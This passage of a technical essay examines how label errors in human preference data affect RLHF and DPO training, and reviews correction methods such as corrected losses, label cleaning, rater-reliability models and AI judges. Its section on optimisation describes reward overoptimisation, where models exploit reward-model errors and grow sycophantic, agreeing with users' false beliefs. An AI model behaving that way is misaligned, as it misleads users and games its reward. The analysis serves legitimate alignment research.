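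Label noise also compresses large score gaps more than small ones. With an ε of 0.2, a 60% preference keeps 59% of its score gap, while a 99% preference keeps only 29%. No answer can receive more than 80% of the labels, so the gap never exceeds 1.39. The reward model will then give a dangerous answer that everybody would reject only a slightly lower score than a mediocre one that most people would reject.

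Ordinary hesitation between similar answers has a milder effect. If tired or hurried raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula with every score difference halved, the learned scores will be half as large but keep the same proportions.

### Errors that depend on the answer

Flips can reverse the order if they favour one kind of answer. Let ε₁ be the chance that a rater who should prefer A picks B, and ε₂ the chance of the opposite mistake. Then

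observed p = (1 − ε₁)p + ε₂(1 − p)

Suppose A is short and accurate, B is long and padded, and careful raters would prefer A 60% of the time. Hurried raters choose B in 30% of the cases where a careful rater would choose A, and choose A in 5% of the cases where a careful rater would choose B. Overall, 20% of the labels are wrong, the same as in the earlier example. If 20% of the labels were flipped at random, A would win 56% of the comparisons, but with these errors it wins only 44%. More labels from these raters would make the reward model more likely to score B above A.

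Difficulty can have the same effect. Raters who cannot check a difficult proof may choose whichever version sounds more confident. If they do, and the wrong version sounds more confident in 60% of such pairs, 60% of the labels are wrong. If the raters mislabel only 5% of an equal number of easy pairs, the overall error rate is 32.5%, which hides that most labels on the hard pairs are wrong.

According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), label errors in preference data typically depend on the prompt, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulated preference flips that depend on features of the pair, including length. The performance of DPO and a related method fell rapidly as these flips became more common.

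### Experiments with added label noise

Researchers can measure the damage from inconsistent labels by reversing some on purpose. An early benchmark, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), used simulated teachers that compared short clips of simulated robots. One teacher always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, one reversed 10% of those answers, and another sampled its answers from the Bradley–Terry model. Others gave more weight to the end of a clip, skipped pairs of bad clips, or rated clips with similar rewards as equal.

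Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, which did fairly well with correct labels but often did poorly with the two teachers who could choose the wrong clip. The robot and the reward model learned in turns, so early mistakes could affect which clips the teacher saw later, as in IEC. On a difficult walking task, letting the teacher skip pairs or call ties worked better than getting a definite answer to every question, which supports giving raters a "no difference" button.

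In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) flipped labels in three datasets, trained reward models for language models on them, and measured how often the reward models preferred the right answer.

| Training data | Test | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Held-out pairs | 68.1% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 72.6% | 67.3% | 62.6% |
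| Skywork-Reward | RewardBench | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |

The model trained on Skywork-Reward, a carefully selected dataset, lost the most accuracy, partly because it started with the most. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a smaller effect on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. With 25% random label noise, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.4%. This noise replaced labels with random ones, so some of the new labels were still correct. Systematically shifting the ratings of preference strength had little effect, with accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%.

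Accuracy can understate the damage that noisy labels do to a reward model. Wu flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained two kinds of network on them. With 10% flipped, the smaller network's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but it reversed its preference on 11% of the test pairs compared with the model trained on unflipped labels. Two models trained on the same labels would also disagree on some pairs. Errors in the test labels also shrink the measured difference in accuracy between models. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 74% and one that is right 80% of the time scores 68%, so a ten-point difference shrinks to six.

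The average score gap halved when Wu had flipped about 16% of the labels for the smaller network and 33% for the larger one. The flip formula predicts halving at 19% for a preference of 90% and at 25% for one close to even, so these results roughly match it. The changes in order are more worrying than the halved gap, which could be restored by doubling every score. The smaller network's scores also correlated more strongly with answer length, rising from 0.16 without flips to 0.29 with 30% flipped, although the flips did not favour long answers.

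Experiments disagree about whether it matters which labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between purely random flips and errors that were more common on close pairs. Wu found that reversing the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. However, Gao's simulated raters got close pairs wrong at most half the time on average, whereas Wu reversed all of the closest pairs, which is closer to bias than to random error. Wu argues that the model learns mostly from close pairs. That holds when pairs are labelled correctly, but a reversed label on a clear pair pushes the model strongly in the wrong direction, so the mild effect of those reversals is still surprising.

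Gao and colleagues also measured the final behaviour of language models. They treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, had simulated raters label pairs of answers with a chosen share of errors, and trained a smaller language model on the labels with DPO. Below 30% wrong labels, each further ten percentage points of errors reduced the trained model's win rate against its original version by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45%, but made the model worse at 50%.

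More recent results show a clear loss at lower noise levels. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a model trained with DPO on 10% flipped labels won 45.9% of comparisons against one trained on clean labels. With 30% flipped, it won 34.5%. The two studies use different baselines, and a model can easily beat its untrained version while still being much worse than it would have been with better labels.

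Added noise also comes on top of errors already in the data. If 25% of the original labels are wrong and a researcher flips 30% at random, the total is

0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 40%

An experiment that adds 30% noise to HH-RLHF may therefore be testing the range where Gao and colleagues saw performance start to fall steeply.

### How optimisation magnifies errors

In the idealised version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training changes the probability of each answer in a simple way:

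new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, so the reward model scores it about 0.4 higher. As optimisation gets stronger, the share of agreeing answers rises to 39% with a β of 1, 76% with a β of 5, and 96% with a β of 10.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. For each of a set of questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-N selection increased agreement on those questions as N grew, and reduced it on the others. The difference in scores therefore predicts the change in behaviour, but the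 test doesn't show that rater bias caused the difference.

Randomly flipped labels can also change whether training makes a behaviour more or less common. In a hypothetical example, raters compare an agreeing answer with each of ten corrections. They choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine of the corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. The agreeing answer's score is then 0.09 below the corrections' average, so gentle optimisation makes agreement less common. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the large score gap shrinks much more than the nine small ones, and the agreeing answer ends up 0.08 above the corrections' average. Gentle optimisation now makes agreement more common, although no pair has changed order. Strong optimisation would eventually favour the excellent correction in both cases.

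Searching through more answers also finds more that the reward model overrates, just as a search on a surrogate finds overrated posters. Wu tested this by drawing up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and keeping the one with the highest score. Wu then judged the chosen answers by the scores of the model trained on unflipped labels, which served as the true standard. By that standard, the improvement from selection shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and it vanished at 50%. Yet every reward model, even the one trained on 50% flips, gave its chosen answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew.

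The score and real quality also diverge in reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues trained one language model with a reward model that had learned from the original labels, and another with a reward model that had learned from the labels after 30% were flipped. The first language model had a win rate of 74.3% and the second 48.7%. The second improved at first and then got worse, according to a separate scoring model. It also moved further from the original language model, which gave it more opportunity to exploit errors in the reward.

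Optimising too hard can cause this decline even without deliberately flipped labels, because no reward model is perfect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this by treating a large reward model as the true standard and training smaller ones to imitate it. In its reinforcement learning experiments, penalising KL divergence from the original model did not measurably improve the true score reached at a given divergence. Later work has often added label noise to such tests, including 25% and 35% in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), 15% noise lowered the true score under every algorithm tested.

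In the 2025 paper, people also judged a language model at two points in an ordinary training run. They rated it better than the original after 79 steps and much worse after 158, although the reward model's scores kept rising. A developer who looked only at those scores would have kept the later version.

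## Correcting label errors in preference learning

Developers can deal with label errors during labelling, through the reward model's loss function, or by cleaning the finished dataset. Starting during labelling is best because developers can still ask the rater again. Later, they have to infer which labels are wrong.

### Ties and strength of preference

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. Raters could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the clips' scores together, and left out the pairs that raters couldn't compare.

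Ties can also have a probability of their own. In the Rao–Kupper model, which *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts for DPO, an answer's lead has to overcome a threshold α:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B − α)))

The formula for B swaps the two scores, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. With an α of 0.5, raters call two equally good answers a tie 24% of the time. This falls to 9% when the scores differ by 2.20. There has been little evidence from real ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from a similar model, but without human labels that included ties. In the chatbot comparisons for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people called 148 of 821 pairs "about the same", so forcing a choice would have affected nearly a fifth of that dataset.

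Raters can also say how strongly they prefer an answer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) multiplies the loss by this strength, rated from 1 to 3. If the model scores the rejected answer 3 points higher, a slight preference gives a loss of 3.05 and a strong one 9.15. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead requires a larger score gap for stronger preferences, increasing the gap in equal steps by default. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses the multiplied loss, citing evidence that it works better than the ordinary loss or a required gap.

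Multiplying should also limit the damage from errors, because errors are more common among slight preferences. The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implied error rates of 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. A label's value is proportional to (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate, so one strong label is worth about 2.8 slight ones. But multiplying also makes a careless click on "much better" do three times the damage of one on "slightly better".

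### Checking the raters

Repeating questions is a way to measure how consistent raters are. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then repeated some pairs after a long delay with the order reversed. Raters gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 repeats. They also gave pairs of identical responses the top mark in 46 of 48 judgments. These easy checks catch people who aren't reading, but someone can pass nearly all of them and still be inconsistent on ordinary pairs.

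The same limit applies to golden questions, which have known answers and are hidden among the ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes using them to monitor preference raters. They are hard to write because raters may legitimately prefer different answers, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out. Any one rater's effect on the finished language model is also too delayed and noisy to serve as a check.

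Companies have disagreed about how strictly to screen raters. OpenAI selected raters for InstructGPT partly by their agreement with its researchers. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Anthropic's team did not filter by agreement in 2022 and banned only a few people whose work was very poor. The team hoped a larger, more varied dataset would be as worthwhile as a smaller one with more checks. The two projects differ in too many other ways to show which policy was better. Screening by agreement also selects raters who share the researchers' taste, whether or not those raters are careful.

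Training annotators before they start labelling carries less of this risk if it teaches the task rather than the preferred answers. *PLLuM* (2025), a project to build Polish language models, made every annotator complete a calibration phase first. Meta tested annotators' reading and writing, and their understanding of its guidelines, although *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that these tests may not have covered the people who gave preference labels. Neither source compares trained and untrained annotators.

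Annotators' reading patterns can indicate which pairs need a second opinion. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to re-read, while those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses at least twice. A program could send pairs that show this back-and-forth reading to another rater instead of discarding them.

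There are sensible rules for session length but little evidence about the best limit. Annotators for *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a dataset of internet memes, worked in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes with breaks of 10 to 15 minutes, and labelled at most 40 to 50 memes a day. The team set the daily cap after annotators reported becoming less attentive beyond it. Preference labelling takes a different amount of effort per item, so a developer should set the limit by repeating clear pairs early and late in a trial session. Longer runs of the same label, such as those in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, are a warning sign that is easier to check.

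### A constant chance of a random answer

Under the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap between two answers grows. Real people sometimes click the wrong button however obvious the choice is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time:

P(A over B) = 0.9 × (Bradley–Terry probability) + 0.05

If 10% of answers are random, half of those are right by chance, so the effect is the same as reversing 5% of labels. The 10% is assumed rather than estimated from repeated questions.

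The constant term greatly reduces the influence of surprising labels. Suppose the model scores A 5 points above B and the rater picks B. The ordinary model gives this choice a probability of 0.7%, and training narrows the gap with a weight of 0.99. With the constant term, the probability is 5.6% and the weight is 0.11, because under this model the choice was probably a slip. This helps if the model is right about A, but a badly wrong model will be slow to learn from the labels that could correct it.

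### The corrected loss

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for reversed labels by subtracting part of the loss on the opposite label:

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss on the given label − ε × loss on the reversed label) / (1 − 2ε)

Here ε is the chance that a label is reversed. Let L be the loss on the right label and L′ the loss on the wrong one. The dataset contains the right label with probability 1 − ε and the wrong one with probability ε, so the average corrected loss is

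((1 − ε)[(1 − ε)L − εL′] + ε[(1 − ε)L′ − εL]) / (1 − 2ε)

The L′ terms cancel, which leaves ((1 − ε)² − ε²)L / (1 − 2ε). Since (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, the average is exactly L, the loss on correct labels. The proof holds only if ε is known and is the same in both directions.

For example, if the model gives the right choice a probability of 0.9, L is 0.11 and L′ is 2.30. With an ε of 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.63 for a right label and 3.04 for a wrong one. When 20% of labels are wrong, the average corrected loss is 0.11, the same as L.

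The correction restores the size of the score gaps but makes the training signal noisier. It increases the difference between the two possible losses from 2.20 to 3.66. In general, it multiplies the standard deviation that reversed labels cause by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.67 at an ε of 0.2 and 5 at 0.4, so the variance rises by factors of 2.8 and 25. Because the correction cannot recover the information lost to label errors, the method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO needs with clean data, as Chowdhury and colleagues prove.

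The correction also increases the weight of every label in training, including the wrong ones. The weight rises by ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33 at an ε of 0.2, and never falls to zero. A large network that sees each pair once can therefore keep lowering its loss by widening the gap in favour of whichever answer is labelled as better. The proof rules this out by limiting the size of the network's parameters. In practice, developers need to stop training early or penalise large gaps.

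Two other losses avoid this problem. Conservative DPO adds the two terms instead of subtracting one:

conservative loss = (1 − ε) × loss on the given label + ε × loss on the reversed label

This stops the gap from growing without limit, but it compresses real differences even further. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses losses whose values on a label and its reverse sum to a constant c. If a share ε of labels is reversed, the average loss is (1 − 2ε)L + εc, where L is the average loss with correct labels. This has its minimum in the same place as L for any ε below 0.5, so the method doesn't need an estimate of ε. The learned scores put the answers in the right order, but the gaps between them no longer measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

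### When ε is wrong

As shown earlier, reversing 20% of labels reduces a 90% preference for A to 74%. With enough data, training with the corrected loss gives a preference of (0.74 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the assumed error rate.

| ε used in the loss | Learned preference for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 90% | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 3.89 |
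| 0.3 | none | Grows without limit |

It is safer to underestimate ε than to overestimate it. An underestimate leaves some of the compression uncorrected, but an overestimate exaggerates preferences, and with ε at 0.26 or above, the loss in this example has no minimum.

Estimating ε from the flip rate on repeated questions can give a value that is much too high. Raters who prefer A 90% of the time because the answers are fairly close will contradict themselves on 18% of repeats, which the formula for hidden repeats converts to an error rate of 10%. The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for this inconsistency, so correcting for it again with an ε of 0.1 would turn the 90% preference into certainty. Developers should estimate ε from pairs with an obvious winner, where nearly all contradictions are slips. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning ε by cross-validation, and *The Hitchhiker's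 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a practical range of 0.05 to 0.2.

No single ε can correct errors that favour one kind of answer. In the example of hurried raters drawn to long, padded answers, 20% of the labels were wrong and the short, accurate answer's share fell from 60% to 44%. With an ε of 0.2, the corrected loss strengthens the bias by lowering that share further, to 40%.

In the first tests, which suited the correction well, Chowdhury and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews, treated a sentiment classifier's ratings as correct, and reversed 40% of the labels at random. On the noisy labels, corrected DPO scored 0.99, ordinary DPO 0.88, and conservative DPO 0.83. DPO trained on clean labels also scored 0.99. When they trained a separate reward model instead, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

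Results on existing datasets are worse. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four public datasets without adding errors. A separate reward model gave average scores of about 4 to 6.5, with corrected DPO 0.5 to 1.8 points below ordinary DPO on all four datasets. The settings may have suited ordinary DPO better, but these datasets contain many real errors, so one would expect a general remedy to help on at least one of them. Correcting for errors that aren't there can hurt performance as much as ignoring real errors. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), two other robust methods scored 40.0 and 35.3 on clean data, against 55.0 for DPO. With low added noise, they scored 54.8 and 63.9, against 45.0 for DPO.

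### Errors that vary by example

*When Human Preferences Flip* replaces the single ε with an estimate for each pair. A small model predicts the chance that a label is reversed from the lengths of the answers, how predictable their text is, and how far apart the language model scores them. Training alternates between this error model and the language model. If the estimate for a pair is above 0.5, the language model learns the opposite of the label.

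The test reversed labels according to the same kinds of features. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the UltraFeedback dataset with different shares of labels reversed. It picked the right answer this often:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Conservative DPO | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| Corrected DPO, one ε | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
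| Separate ε for each pair | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

The numbers in the last row hardly fall because the added errors followed a pattern that the error model could learn. People's errors may be less predictable. The test came closest to ordinary data when it had no added flips. In that case, the method's answers beat the starting model's 66.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for DPO.

A more basic difficulty is that the observed preference (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) stays the same if p becomes 1 − p and ε becomes 1 − ε. Raters who like long answers and seldom make mistakes therefore produce the same labels as raters who like short answers and usually pick the answer they like less. The paper's method first trains the language model on the given labels, which favours the explanation that raters seldom make mistakes. Carefully checked labels would be better evidence, particularly before a program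 reverses any labels.

### Removing or reversing suspect labels

Suppose 20% of human labels are wrong and a second judge, whose errors are independent, is wrong 25% of the time. They disagree on 35% of pairs, and the human is wrong on only 43% of those. Reversing the human's label wherever they disagree reproduces the second judge's labels and raises the error rate to 25%. Removing those pairs leaves 65% of the data, with an error rate of 7.7%.

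Yeh and Li compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data and found that removing suspect comparisons generally worked better than reversing their labels. Their most reliable method checked each label against six public reward models and treated it as suspect if more than half disagreed. The figures below are the average rewards after training with DPO.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect labels removed | Suspect labels reversed |
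|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

The researchers looked at 50 suspect pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, which reversing the label does not fix. Removing poor prompts may account for as much of the improvement as removing wrong labels, because one method that ignored the labels and kept only the most complex prompts also raised the average reward on three of the four datasets. In *RLTHF*, by contrast, reversing suspect labels helped, so the effect of reversing labels depends on how accurately the program finds the wrong ones.

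Developers without outside reward models can train an ensemble and average its scores. The models in an ensemble differ in their random starting points or in the sample of data they are trained on. Christiano and colleagues trained each model on a random resample of the comparisons. Yeh and Li tested a method that trains eight models on the dataset and removes the comparisons whose labels fit the models worst. This method scored slightly higher than no cleaning on three datasets and lower on UltraFeedback. All eight models learn from the same labels, so they also learn any bias the raters share.

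There is also no reliable figure for how much data to remove. Yeh and Li suggest 20% to 30%, but on UltraFeedback the eight-model method did worse than no cleaning at every share from 10% to 40%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* ran a standard error-detection program on five datasets, and the share of examples it flagged ranged from 1.4% to 47.8%. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF, whereas *RLTHF* identified 25% as suspect. These figures measure how often a program disagrees with the labels, and the program can be wrong too.

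The paper's own method leaves out labels that contradict those of similar texts. It matches each example to one of the model's predictions, with a penalty that grows with their differences in meaning and score. The developer sets the share of examples that must be matched, and the program drops the examples with the largest penalties.

Any such filter can treat a minority preference as an error. Suppose 70% of people prefer a formal answer and 30% a casual one, and nobody makes a mistake. The right score gap is 0.85. A filter that removes every label the model considers unlikely will delete all the votes for the casual answer, leaving what looks like unanimous support for the formal one. The filter can also delete correct labels on hard questions, where a careful expert who spots a flaw may be outvoted by everyone who missed it.

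*PrefMoE* (2026) shows that this problem grows with the number of annotators. On simulated robot tasks, a method that filters out suspect labels performed worse as more annotators introduced more conflicting preferences, even though the total number of comparisons stayed the same. PrefMoE instead divides the comparisons among several specialised networks, and its performance barely changed.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend finding out why a label is unstable before deciding what to do with it. If a person gives very different ratings to a routine greeting, they probably have no real preference, and the developer can drop those ratings or reduce their weight. Someone who chooses option A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may still be worth learning. If the wording of the question changes the answers, the developer should fix the question. Some raters may take "helpful" to mean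 informative while others take it to mean emotionally supportive. Consistency checks miss this important case because each group may be perfectly consistent.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

When several people label the same pairs, a program can estimate whose labels to trust. In the simplest version, rater j has a reliability β_j:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β_j (r_A − r_B)))

A careless rater has a β_j near zero, so their labels barely affect the scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that β_j is the same in every context, so a rater who is excellent on poetry but guesses on mathematics gets one average value.

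Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use a more detailed model, based on a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Each rater has a table with the chance that they will answer A, B or "tie" for each possible true preference. The program goes through these steps:

1. It estimates the true preference for each pair from the votes and the current tables.
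2. It updates each rater's table to fit those estimates, and repeats both steps until they settle.
3. It removes pairs that it considers ties.
4. It trains with DPO, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and picks A, while two others are right 60% of the time and pick B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) / (0.6/0.4)², or 4 to 1. The program chooses A with 80% confidence, although the majority chose B.

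The researchers tested this on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons from 227 identified annotators, and on HelpSteer2. The method raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%, which means much of its effect comes from removing pairs. With a Llama 3 model and DPO, it raised the win rate against GPT-4 on a set of hard questions from 43.7% to 46.6%. Removing the pairs about which annotators felt least confident gave 45.2%, about half the improvement for much less work. With Qwen2.5, the method lowered the win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%.

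HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so the program treated everyone who gave the first label as one person, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. The largest improvement was on this dataset, where the win rate of SimPO, a variant of DPO, rose from 6.1% to 26.1%. But the model had scored 36.9% before any preference training, so the method recovered only part of the lost performance.

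In these models, a rater counts as reliable if their judgments are close to those of the other raters. People with unusual but steady tastes will therefore get low scores, and a majority with a shared bias will get high ones. Repeating questions can distinguish people with unusual but steady tastes from careless raters, because their steady tastes lead them to give consistent answers.

Huang's program also gives each rater one table for the whole dataset, so it cannot represent fatigue. A developer could estimate a separate table for each session, or add the time since the last break to a model of example-specific errors. Either change requires repeating pairs with clear answers throughout the work. Without them, a program may attribute errors to fatigue when the rater was answering a run of harder questions.

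### AI judges

Many developers now use a language model to check or replace human labels. An AI judge doesn't tire, but it can be inconsistent in other ways. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small or inexpensive models on 1,120 pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. The order shouldn't change which answer a model prefers, but the verdicts were inconsistent for 25.3% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% with Qwen 3 4B and 76.2% with Llama 3 8B.

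Repeating a question with the options in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of the judges tested, at 0.992, but also one of the strongest position biases. Developers should therefore ask in both orders and, if the answers contradict each other, record a tie or send the pair to a person.

Published flip rates for AI judges are also not always comparable with the flip rates for people given earlier. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines the rate as the share of repeated verdicts that differ from the most common one, so a judge that picks A in eight of ten trials has a flip rate of 20%. But two independent verdicts from a judge with an 80% chance of picking A would disagree 32% of the time, and this is the figure to compare with the rates for people.

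A judge's choices may be consistent and still differ from the user's. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge with access to the user's personal facts predicted 59.6% of clear preferences, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%. Compared with the users, both more often favoured answers that used those facts. A model trained on other participants' choices reached 72.8%. If 15% of these labels were mistakes, a perfect model of the users' taste would still match 85% of them, so most of the AI judge's errors would come from a difference in taste rather than noise in the labels.

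Cleaning with a single AI judge gave mixed results in Yeh and Li's comparison. Removing the labels that did not match GPT-4o's choice raised the average reward on three datasets but lowered it from 6.51 to 5.66 on HelpSteer2. When both answers were harmful, GPT-4o still had to choose one, so it kept about half of these pairs by chance. The six reward models tended to split their votes on such pairs, so these pairs were more likely to be removed.

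An AI judge is more useful for choosing which labels a second person should check than for correcting labels itself. The second person should see the two answers without the original label or the judge's verdict, so that neither influences the choice. They should also check some pairs on which the judge and the first rater agree, because if both prefer long answers, checking only their disagreements would not reveal that bias.

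### Artificial flips and real disagreement

| Method | Errors in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected loss (Chowdhury and colleagues) | 40% random flips | 0.99, against 0.88 for DPO |
| Corrected loss (Yeh and Li) | None added | Below DPO on all four datasets |
| Separate ε for each pair (*When Human Preferences Flip*) | 40% flips that followed a pattern | 70.8% accuracy, against 51.9% for DPO |
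| Removal by six reward models (Yeh and Li) | None added | Above no cleaning on all four datasets |
| Rater reliability (Huang and colleagues) | Disagreement between people | 46.6% wins, against 43.7% for DPO, with Llama 3 on MultiPref |

The scores use different scales and models, so they can only be compared within a row. The largest improvements came when researchers added the kind of error the method was designed to correct. On unaltered data, removing suspect pairs has worked best, although AI models judged the results and may favor the same kinds of responses as the models that did the cleaning. UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI model, and PKU-SafeRLHF's partly do, so only two of Yeh and Li's four datasets have entirely human labels.

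None of the tests in the table measured how often raters contradict themselves. A developer could measure this by having raters judge several hundred pairs again, then estimate ε from the clear pairs and train one model with the correction and one without. The same raters would then compare new answers from both models without knowing which model produced each answer.
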